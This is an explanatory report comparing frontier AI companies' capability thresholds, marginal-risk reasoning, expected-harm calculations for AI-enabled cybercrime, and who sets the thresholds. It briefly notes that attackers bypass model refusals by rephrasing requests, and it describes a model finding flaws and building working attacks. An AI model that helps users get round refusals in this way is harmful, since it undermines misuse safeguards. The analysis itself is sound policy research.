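Suppose a new model gives a chemistry graduate meaningful help in producing a known agent, and the worst likely attack would kill about 200 people. The model crosses OpenAI's High threshold as written, which does not mention a number of deaths, though OpenAI's staff could object that 200 deaths fall short of their definition of severe harm. At Google DeepMind, the model would probably reach only the tracked level if staff counted 200 deaths as significant and not severe. Meta would probably rate the model High, because its list of outcomes includes medium-impact weapons in the hands of low-skilled groups. The model would probably stay below Anthropic's threshold, because Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as the destabilisation of global systems.

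A customer comparing the four model reports might conclude that Anthropic had the safest model, even if all four companies had tested the same one.

OpenAI's Astra is a real example from the cyber domain. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the first public notice that, after testing, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, the company had concluded that it had. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model with stronger protections on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

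Other companies would have classified a model like Astra differently. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Google DeepMind has a single cyber level, which Astra would very likely reach, but it requires misuse safeguards only for external release, not for further development. Google DeepMind also recommends the same modest security level as for biology, reasoning that automated defence and social adaptation would soften the effects of a theft. Meta calls a model "critical" if continuing to develop it could itself contribute to a catastrophe, or if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot mitigate its risks in the planned release. If OpenAI's safeguards work as well as OpenAI believes, Astra might be only High on Meta's scale.

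OpenAI's rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In practice, it paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements but let other work continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training, prompted partly by the Hugging Face break-in, and reported that the largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August.

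The threshold clearly had some effect, since OpenAI accepted delays and higher costs, but it is harder to tell whether it had the promised effect. OpenAI did not write the Critical standard into its 2025 framework, and it released Astra 27 days after its first warning, so it apparently settled the standard and judged the model against it within a few weeks. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a partial pause was the halt that the framework required. If OpenAI had written the standard in 2025, anyone could have compared it with the safeguards that Astra received.

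### Absolute and marginal risk

A fixed baseline helps companies decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. When they then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they can count all of it (absolute risk) or only what the model adds to existing risk (marginal risk).

Google DeepMind combines these approaches. It measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but when it judges residual risk, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected. It may also accept weaker security for its model weights for similar reasons.

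The usual objection is that this lets the accepted level of risk drift upward. Larch 4 added half a percentage point to a 1.5 percent chance of a $200 million fraud. If nine more companies each release a model that adds another half point, the chance rises to 6.5 percent. The expected loss rises from $3 million before Larch 4 to $13 million, above the $10 million that Larch thought tolerable. Yet each of the ten companies added only $1 million to the expected loss and could truthfully report a small marginal risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that the practice could collectively weaken standards over time.

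The companies reply that one firm's restraint does not lower the total risk. If Larch withholds its model, the gang uses a rival's. Anthropic also argues that the world could become less safe if a careful developer pauses while others continue, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind similarly says its recommended security levels have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them.

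The reply is persuasive when a rival's model is a real substitute, but much less so when a developer is the first to reach a dangerous capability, because the gang then has no other model to use. It also assumes that competitors' plans are fixed, although one company's release is one reason others hurry. Finally, it requires knowing how well rivals protect their models, which a company can rarely verify and has an interest in underestimating.

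OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but they still allow its standard to fall as that developer's does.

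### Why Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations

In version 3 of its policy, introduced in February 2026, Anthropic restructured its thresholds to address this problem. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new one has a table that lists thresholds alongside what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends every frontier developer do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans regardless of competitors, but says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and others race ahead, has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

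The columns differ greatly in places. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably bypass its restrictions. It thinks this would probably require security near level 4 on RAND's five-level scale. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

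Anthropic also stopped specifying most safeguards in advance. It says it cannot yet describe in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough, so it recommends "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. It acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and would like outside bodies, ultimately regulators, to judge these arguments.

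Part of the old commitment survives, with conditions. If Anthropic has a model able to automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise covers the case where the companies' reply about restraint is weakest, but Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether the condition applies.

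It also has rules for using a marginal argument. If it judges the absolute risk from the industry's models to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

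The new arrangement is more candid than a promise the company no longer expected to keep, because readers can see which safeguards Anthropic thinks a danger calls for and which it will provide on its own. But crossing a threshold now commits the company to much less. Anthropic could report that it had crossed a threshold and fallen short of its own recommendation for the industry, and still be following its policy. The rules on marginal arguments would make a gradual rise in risk visible, but they set no limit on it.

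### How outsiders have compared the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine elements that most of the published policies share: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, full elicitation of a model's abilities during tests, a schedule for testing, accountability, and a process for updating the policy. These are shared topics, and the commitments under them can differ. For example, under "conditions for halting development", one policy might require the company to stop a training run, while another might require only a meeting.

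In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published grades for twelve frameworks, assessing how much each company had committed to. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 grades comes with supporting quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees with its grade can see what to dispute.

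Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted, for every criterion, the best practice found at any of the twelve companies.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
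| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Thresholds belong to the last row, where even the combined best practices reach only 39 percent. Companies can improve their governance by copying a competitor, but they will find few good examples of well-founded thresholds in the industry. The researchers point out that governance has precedents elsewhere, while some of the methods needed to analyse AI risk are still being developed.

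The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by Campos and others, and Campos is also one of the graders, so a low score partly measures disagreement with one approach to risk management. The researchers judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The grades also predate Anthropic's version 3, Google DeepMind's tracked levels and OpenAI's second framework. Anthropic might now gain points for its plans for outside review and lose some for no longer specifying safeguards in advance.

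The criticism of the language is less dated than the scores. Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision. The researchers also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

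## How a threshold can be derived from expected harm or from the pace of progress

Most developers set capability thresholds without estimating how much harm each one corresponds to. Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate this and to set minimum thresholds that all developers could share. Any company could still choose a stricter threshold. Anterola and colleagues worry that when nobody can compare thresholds, a company can release a model faster or more openly than its rivals while claiming similar commitments, and the rivals then feel pressure to follow.

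A threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons can be derived from expected harm. For automated AI research, the threshold can be based on how fast models are improving, because nobody can yet show how that ability would lead to a specific harm.

### The expected-harm model

The calculation begins with a pathway, meaning one kind of attack by one kind of attacker, such as phishing by low-skilled criminals. The expected harm from pathway j in a year is

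Eⱼ = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

Here Nⱼ is the number of attempts in a year, Pⱼ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and hⱼ is the average harm from a success, in dollars for cyberattacks or casualties for biological weapons. Analysts calculate Eⱼ for a world with AI and again for a world without it. They subtract, then add up the differences across all pathways:

ΔE = Σⱼ (Eⱼ with AI − Eⱼ without AI)

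ΔE is the harm AI adds if any customer can use the model on the developer's servers. For any other kind of release, r, analysts multiply by an exposure scalar, sᵣ:

ΔEᵣ = sᵣ × ΔE

The scalar is 1 for public access. It is lower if only vetted customers can use the model, and it can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because people can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety training.

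Larch could use the method like this. All the figures are made up.

| Pathway | Attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake security desk, without AI | 10,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Fake security desk, with AI | 20,000 | 3% | $20,000 | $12 million |
| False invoices, without AI | 500 | 10% | $100,000 | $5 million |
| False invoices, with AI | 600 | 15% | $100,000 | $9 million |

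AI adds $10 million on the first pathway and $4 million on the second, so ΔE is $14 million, which is over Larch's limit of $10 million a year. If Larch published the weights and the scalar were 2, the added harm would be $28 million. With vetted customers only and a scalar of 0.1, it would be $1.4 million. Larch can also work backward from its limit, which is about 71 percent of $14 million, so it has to prevent at least 29 percent of the harm that public access would cause.

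The success rate often has to be estimated with a small model of the attack. If an attack has three steps and each succeeds half the time once the previous one has worked, the whole attack succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. If an attacker tries two independent ways in, with a 40 percent chance of success for one and 30 percent for the other, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58 percent.

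### The cyber calibration

Anterola and colleagues use as their baseline an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate is scaled up from surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and was checked against global spending on security. It includes direct losses and the costs of response and defence, but excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The FBI recorded only $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, but that figure covers just the losses people reported to it.

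The team then divided the $500 billion among ten pathways in five tiers of attacker, and chose values for how many attempts AI would add and how often those would succeed. The reference model was Claude Mythos Preview. For phishing, they started from 80 million attempts a year and assumed that AI would add another 20 percent, that 12 percent of the extra attempts would succeed, and that each success would cost $10,000, for a total of $19.2 billion. For break-ins at large companies, they assumed 10 percent more attempts and a 60 percent success rate, taken from Mythos Preview's completion rate on the simulated corporate network.

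| Tier of attacker | Baseline harm a year | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1: phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 2: business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| 3: ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| 4: attacks using unknown flaws or software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
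| 5: infrastructure and national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

They compare the $67.9 billion total with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law. To stay within that figure, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. For a $500 million benchmark, the limit would be about 0.74 percent.

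| Release | Exposure scalar | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Almost 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The scalar for vetted customers rises with the attacker's skill, because a hobbyist rarely passes an identity check but a government can set up a convincing front company. The team concludes from these figures that, as of June 2026, only internal use of the most advanced models clearly stayed under the benchmark. Access for vetted customers might also stay under it, but only if independent audits showed that the controls were good enough. Auditors would need to know how often false identities pass the checks, how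 often users get round refusals, and how easily someone could steal an account or the model weights.

Companies don't currently publish anything that answers this directly. Actual exposure may be higher or lower than the 8.5 percent suggested by Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 percent. An attacker can raise it by rephrasing a refused request and trying again, while account checks may lower it by keeping that attacker out altogether.

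### Problems with the calibration

The largest problem is the inputs. Anterola and colleagues describe them as their own priors, meaning unverified starting estimates, and cite no source for the exposure scalars. They also chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion. The large share from phishing and email fraud is therefore an assumption rather than a finding.

Their conclusion about public access would hold even if their estimates were far off. With a baseline of $100 billion, public access still adds $13.6 billion. At the central baseline, the total would fall below $1 billion only if there were nearly 70 times fewer extra attempts than they assumed. Their conclusion about vetted customers is much more sensitive to error, because it depends almost entirely on scalars that nobody has measured.

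Some of the modelling choices also make a large difference:

- The calibration counts the harm from extra attempts but gives existing attackers no benefit from AI. Their general equation would include that benefit. If existing attackers in the lowest three tiers had the same success rates as the newcomers, AI would add about $164 billion in those tiers alone, and the exposure limit would fall to about 0.6 percent.
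- The team has two estimates of how often an attack on a large company succeeds. The simulated network gives 60 percent, while multiplying the separate steps gives 8.4 percent. Using the lower one would cut the contribution of tier 3 from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. The team reports the sevenfold gap and leaves it unresolved.
- Defenders get no help from AI. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm in the lowest two tiers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

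The comparison with the legal figure is weaker than any of these. California's $1 billion applies to a single incident, but the $67.9 billion is a year's total, mostly from small crimes. The phishing row, for instance, consists of about 1.9 million extra successes at $10,000 each. The team acknowledges the mismatch and uses $1 billion only as a reference point.

A fairer comparison uses the same inputs but applies the $1 billion line to each incident. Only the two pathways in tier 5 have an average loss above that line, and there AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or one every 380 years. This surely understates the risk, because some attacks in other pathways would also cost more than $1 billion. Attacks through software suppliers, for example, cost $500 million on average in the calibration. Still, the same assumptions can make a model look either 68 times over the line or hardly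 dangerous, depending on whether the line applies to a year or an incident.

The cyber threshold that the team proposes also does not follow from the dollar figures. They calculate that a model that never completes the full simulated network attack already adds $49.9 billion a year, so a $1 billion limit would have required action long before the first completion. Their threshold instead calls for stronger safeguards as soon as a model completes the attack once, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of trials set in advance. They state the rule using the lower end of a confidence interval to avoid depending on one lucky run, but with the interval they chose, a single success is enough to put that end above zero. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended targets.

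They say that the threshold does not depend on the harm calculation. No model had completed the attack before 2026, and they regard the change from never to sometimes as a clear enough reason to act. This is a sensible argument for a capability threshold. It would have applied to both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, when only OpenAI had a cyber threshold. The harm model is more useful for deciding how to release a model that has crossed the threshold.

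### Why there is no number for biological weapons

The same equation applies to biological weapons, but the team fills in none of its terms. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern history, so there is little data on attempts, success rates or casualties. Analysts can correct bad cyber estimates using crime surveys and breach reports, but for biological weapons they can only ask experts to imagine how a hypothetical attacker would fare, with no record to check the answers against.

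The available tests do not fill the gap. Many of them measure whether a model knows or can explain things, and the best models already score near the top on some of these. The main obstacles today are acquiring practical skill and physical materials, which the tests cover poorly. Trials with volunteers come closest to the full task, but only Anthropic runs them in the form the team considers most relevant, and nobody outside the company can repeat them. The trials showed uplift of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, just short of the 2 times that Anthropic had set as a signal. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise.

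Anterola and colleagues argue that better information helps an attacker little if they still cannot do the practical work. That depends on how good the attacker's information already was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the practical stage succeeds 1 percent of the time. If the information stage already succeeded 80 percent of the time, a perfect AI adviser would raise the overall chance of success from 0.8 to 1 percent. If it had succeeded only 20 percent of the time, the same adviser would raise the overall chance from 0.2 to 1 percent, a fivefold increase. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation is reducing the practical obstacles.

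They specify how a threshold could be defined but do not set one. Stronger safeguards would apply if, in a simulation based on experts' estimates, an attacker's chance of success rose by more than a set amount, such as a doubling, and the gains came at the practical stages. Nobody has collected those estimates yet.

### A threshold based on the pace of progress

Automated AI research could make every other risk arrive sooner, leaving less time to build defences. Anterola and colleagues found no way to model this harm, so they looked for a limit that the three largest developers had in effect already accepted. In the versions they compared, OpenAI's limit was a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's was two years' worth of progress in one year. Google DeepMind referred only to progress "substantially accelerating"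 from historical rates.

If "several months" means three, the OpenAI and Anthropic limits both imply 12 months of extra progress. OpenAI's limit is five times the normal pace, which brings 15 months' worth of progress in three months. Anthropic's is double the pace for a year, which brings 24 months' worth. The team based its proposed threshold on OpenAI's limit because a model that crosses it should have crossed the others too. The proposed threshold is progress at five times the trend or more for at least three months.

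To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number and can take in new benchmarks as old ones become too easy. If a company's new model scores C₂ at time t₂ and an earlier one scored C₁ at time t₁, the rate of progress is

r = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times r₀, the trend over a fixed past period, and the two models are at least three months apart. The period has to be fixed because a moving baseline would rise with the acceleration and hide it.

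They tried this on Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about four and a half months earlier, so the rate of progress was 43.6 points a year. The trend rate, from an earlier pair of Claude models 357 days apart, was 16.4 points a year. The first rate is 2.66 times the second, well short of the threshold of five. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

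The result is approximate because the team had to read the scores from Anthropic's PDF and drew their trend line between only two models. To change the conclusion, an error would still have to nearly halve the trend or double the recent gain.

A bigger weakness is how much acceleration the rule permits. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the threshold. That pace would have crossed the threshold in Anthropic's doubling rule. The team accepts this because it wants a minimum that nobody could refuse, but such a low minimum gives little protection against steady acceleration.

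The threshold also detects acceleration late, because the jump in a new model's score comes from research done before that model existed. Any further acceleration that the model itself causes will show up only in its successors' scores. Companies could also delay a release to stay under the threshold, since outsiders usually know only the release date. A jump in scores may also come from more computing power rather than from AI doing research, so the team suggests checking for a matching jump in computing power. But it also argues that faster progress deserves extra precautions whatever the cause, because the other risks then grow faster too.

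### Asking experts for the missing numbers

For misuse risks, the obvious way to improve on one team's priors is to survey more people carefully. Murray and colleagues collect estimates from experts before and after a discussion, following a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). For every quantity, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They also do short calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning in the discussion. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

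The team then combines the answers by simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the total harm. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible totals, which supports a statement such as "a 90 percent chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion". Each run uses only one expert's ranges, so that one expert's high estimate of the number of attacks is not combined with another's low estimate of how often they succeed.

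*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. In seven of the nine, AI systems of the time raised expected harm compared with no AI. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts, higher success rates and more damaging attacks, but none of these was the main factor in every case.

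Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine, ransomware against small companies. The nine experts differed most over quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attacks or the damage. Their estimates also spread further apart as the AI in question became more capable, which makes it harder to set thresholds for the most capable systems.

For the other models, the team used a language model to simulate cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans', but when estimating quantities they often predicted much less uplift and expressed more certainty, especially about highly capable AI. Agreement across the nine models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since much of it may come from the same language model's assumptions.

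The method also tends to understate rare disasters. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, so the totals will be too low if a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such attacks separately. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* attempts this for self-spreading programs like WannaCry and NotPetya. It breaks the risk down into what attackers can do, whether they are willing to do it, and the damage that would result, and it includes a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts. This kind of model suits a legal limit on single incidents better than a sum over millions of small frauds does.

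Larger surveys cover broader questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of harm from 24 AI risks over three rounds. Ratings like these can help a government decide which risks to address first, but a developer cannot use them to determine how much a particular model adds to a risk.

### Updating a threshold with a Bayesian network

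Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object to yes-or-no thresholds. A company using such a threshold treats a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous, and cannot express that a model probably has an ability or that new evidence makes this more likely. The researchers propose Bayesian networks instead.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked, uncertain quantities. Each node represents one quantity, such as how convincing a model's phishing emails are, and has a probability for each of its possible states. Defences can have nodes too. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. When there is new evidence about one node, such as a benchmark result, a crime report or an expert's opinion, a program recalculates the probabilities of the others.

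Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing but do not give its probabilities, so the following example is invented except for two click rates, which come from an experiment they cite. In that experiment, people clicked on 54 percent of AI-written phishing messages and 12 percent of ordinary ones. They clicked on messages written by human experts about as often as on the AI-written ones.

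Suppose Larch thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model can write at the expert level, and that a company's email filter stops 80 percent of phishing messages. The chance that an employee clicks on a given message is then

0.2 × (0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.12) = 4.9 percent

Larch has set its threshold at 7 percent. It now runs a test that an expert-level model would pass 90 percent of the time and a weaker model 20 percent of the time, and its model passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is at the expert level rises to

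(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66 percent

Replacing 30 percent with 66 percent raises the chance of a click to 7.9 percent, which is over the threshold. If the company then installed a filter that stopped 90 percent of messages, the chance would fall to 4.0 percent with no change to the model. Larch can also reason from effect to cause. If an employee clicks on a message, the chance that the model writes at the expert level rises again, from 66 to about 90 percent.

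The verdict in this example also depends heavily on how often weaker models pass the test, which is easy to overlook. If they passed half the time rather than a fifth, the chance of a click would reach only 6.1 percent and Larch would stay under its threshold. Developers rarely know how often a model without a dangerous ability would pass a test for it.

Jackson and colleagues note that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, and that some of it comes from security companies that may profit from making a threat look serious. They also note that someone has to keep revising the network's structure as well as its numbers. Because there is no record of past "intolerable" risks to check the results against, they suggest indirect checks, such as whether the network would have predicted recent attacks. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, but simplify it by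 treating each step as a success or a failure and leaving out many of the links between factors.

### The dispute over putting numbers on risk

Critics of these methods can point to false precision. The baseline behind the $67.9 billion total could be five times too high or half the true figure, and most of the other inputs are guesses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. A company could also adjust such inputs to get the answer it wanted, as with Larch's guess of a 2 percent chance of fraud.

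The lack of base rates is a more basic problem. The US aviation authority requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flying hours, and a century of accident records helps engineers judge their estimates. Cyber analysts have partial records, and those who study biological weapons have almost none. Murray and colleagues admit that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

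Multiplying estimates also leaves out how attackers and defenders respond to each other. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about the nine cyber models, pointed out that the number of attacks might rise sharply once an attack became very profitable, and that defenders losing a lot of money would then improve their defences. The respondent agreed but doubted that asking experts for the total risk would work any better. Experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, and a broad question hides more of their reasoning.

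The main argument for stating numbers is that companies already rely on them implicitly. A company that calls a model's uplift "significant" must have some idea of how much is too much, and one that releases a model to vetted customers assumes its checks keep out enough of the people who would misuse it. Omitting the figures does not make these judgments more cautious, and it prevents anyone from finding errors in them.

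Numerical predictions can also be publicly shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage does not rise at all, something in the model needs correcting, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to disprove. Some of these checks may soon be possible. Murray and colleagues' model predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI systems can do every task in BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. The cause would still be hard to identify, because AI systems and criminals' use of them are both changing quickly.

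Supporters of quantitative risk estimates often cite the nuclear industry. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* includes a comparison with WASH-1400, a 1975 American study of reactor accidents whose first estimates were imperfect but gave others something specific to dispute. The comparison supports publishing rough estimates now, but not relying on them to decide whether to release a model.

For the same reason, a developer would do better to publish the inputs to its estimate than the total expected harm. Readers can then ask for evidence about the identity checks if they see that a release depends on keeping out 98.5 percent of harmful use, or substitute another baseline if they doubt the one given. Where the inputs do not exist, as with biological weapons, an empty cell in the table is more useful than a guess because it shows what research is needed.

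Better estimates would not settle how much harm is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues call this a question for society rather than statistics. They point out that most people exposed to AI-enabled attacks did not choose the risk and have little influence over the companies and governments that control it.

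## Who sets the thresholds

Companies currently make most of the decisions that Jackson and colleagues would leave to society. They write the capability thresholds, judge whether a model has crossed one, and can reword the thresholds afterwards. Legislatures have defined catastrophic harm and decided which models their laws cover, but a developer in California or the European Union still largely decides how high the risk of catastrophe can be before it must hold a model back.

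### Inside the companies

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval to each risk report and any plans for development or release that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval they need only if an argument about marginal risk plays a major part. The same two people propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds. The board approves the changes after consulting the Trust, which has no veto over them under the policy.

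The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and is one of the people who receive staff reports of possible breaches. This gives one employee a lot of power, which Anthropic limits by letting staff report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command and by sending reports about the officer to at least one board member.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the people who can propose changes to the company's second framework, written for regulators, include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework assigned review of its response plans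 to internal councils, including one on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

By Anterola and colleagues' count, all twelve of the company policies that METR compared have some arrangement for accountability, but only nine include capability thresholds. The accountability arrangements can stop a product team from rushing out a model. They are less useful against a mistake that suits the whole company, because everyone with a vote is part of the company's own governance.

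### What the law fixes

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies the severity of the harm but not its probability. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" and requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose one. One developer could tolerate a 1 percent chance of such an incident each year and another a 0.001 percent chance, and nothing in the definition would determine which threshold was wrong.

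The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has more detailed rules on procedure. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers, justify them, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the company still proposes the criteria for "acceptable". OpenAI's framework, for example, has a section on "systemic risk acceptance determination", followed by the company's own tiers. The EU's AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, but the Code gives it no numerical limit to enforce.

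Legislators have been more precise about which models their laws cover. They use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶ (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). California and New York also use 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore above the European threshold but below those in California and New York. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

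A developer can estimate training compute before it has a model to test, and an outsider can check the figure fairly easily. But better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models with capabilities that once required more compute. To address this, California will have its Department of Technology recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions. Even an up-to-date threshold identifies only which models need closer examination.

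### What the OECD heard

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked experts and the public about thresholds in 2024. Schuett and colleagues sent 98 statements to 379 experts, of whom 166 took part. The answer scale ran from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). A separate public consultation drew 45 people.

| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
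| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest in the survey. The experts were neutral about governments setting outer limits and companies setting individual thresholds, which is roughly the arrangement California and the EU have now.

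Respondents distrusted companies mainly because of conflicts of interest. They agreed strongly that these conflicts can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44). To verify whether a model has crossed a threshold, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

Respondents wanted governments to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46), but were evenly split over strictly banning the sale of models that exceed a risk threshold (an average of 0.00). They showed much stronger support for further scrutiny before release (1.49). The researchers attribute the hesitation over a ban to unreliable risk estimates.

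Respondents from private companies only weakly supported notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5, compared with 1.33 among everyone else). They were neutral about deriving capability thresholds from a stated level of risk, which the others favoured. The private-sector group had only about 25 people, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

Three-fifths of those who gave their location worked in the United States, Britain or France, and many respondents came from the OECD's own network. The researchers never asked in the questionnaire whether thresholds were a good tool, and they admit this may have made thresholds look more popular than they are. Some participants in the consultation doubted that people could agree on the probability of harm.

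The OECD returned to the subject in February 2025, at a session in Paris with what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. People from the nuclear and aviation industries joined AI companies, nonprofits and the EU's AI Office. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants agreed that thresholds involve value judgements, and some warned that a precise probability can hide this. That view is in tension with the survey, in which experts rated input from the public (0.66) well below input from academics (1.43). Technical knowledge helps people estimate a risk, but it doesn't give them special authority to decide whether others should bear it.

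### How other industries settled on a number

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and factories have had to say how safe is safe enough, and they publish the figures.

| Regulator | What the figure limits | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Aviation Administration | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1986 | Risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for an average person living near a plant | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
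| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1986 | Risk of fatal cancer from a plant's operation for people living in the area | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes |
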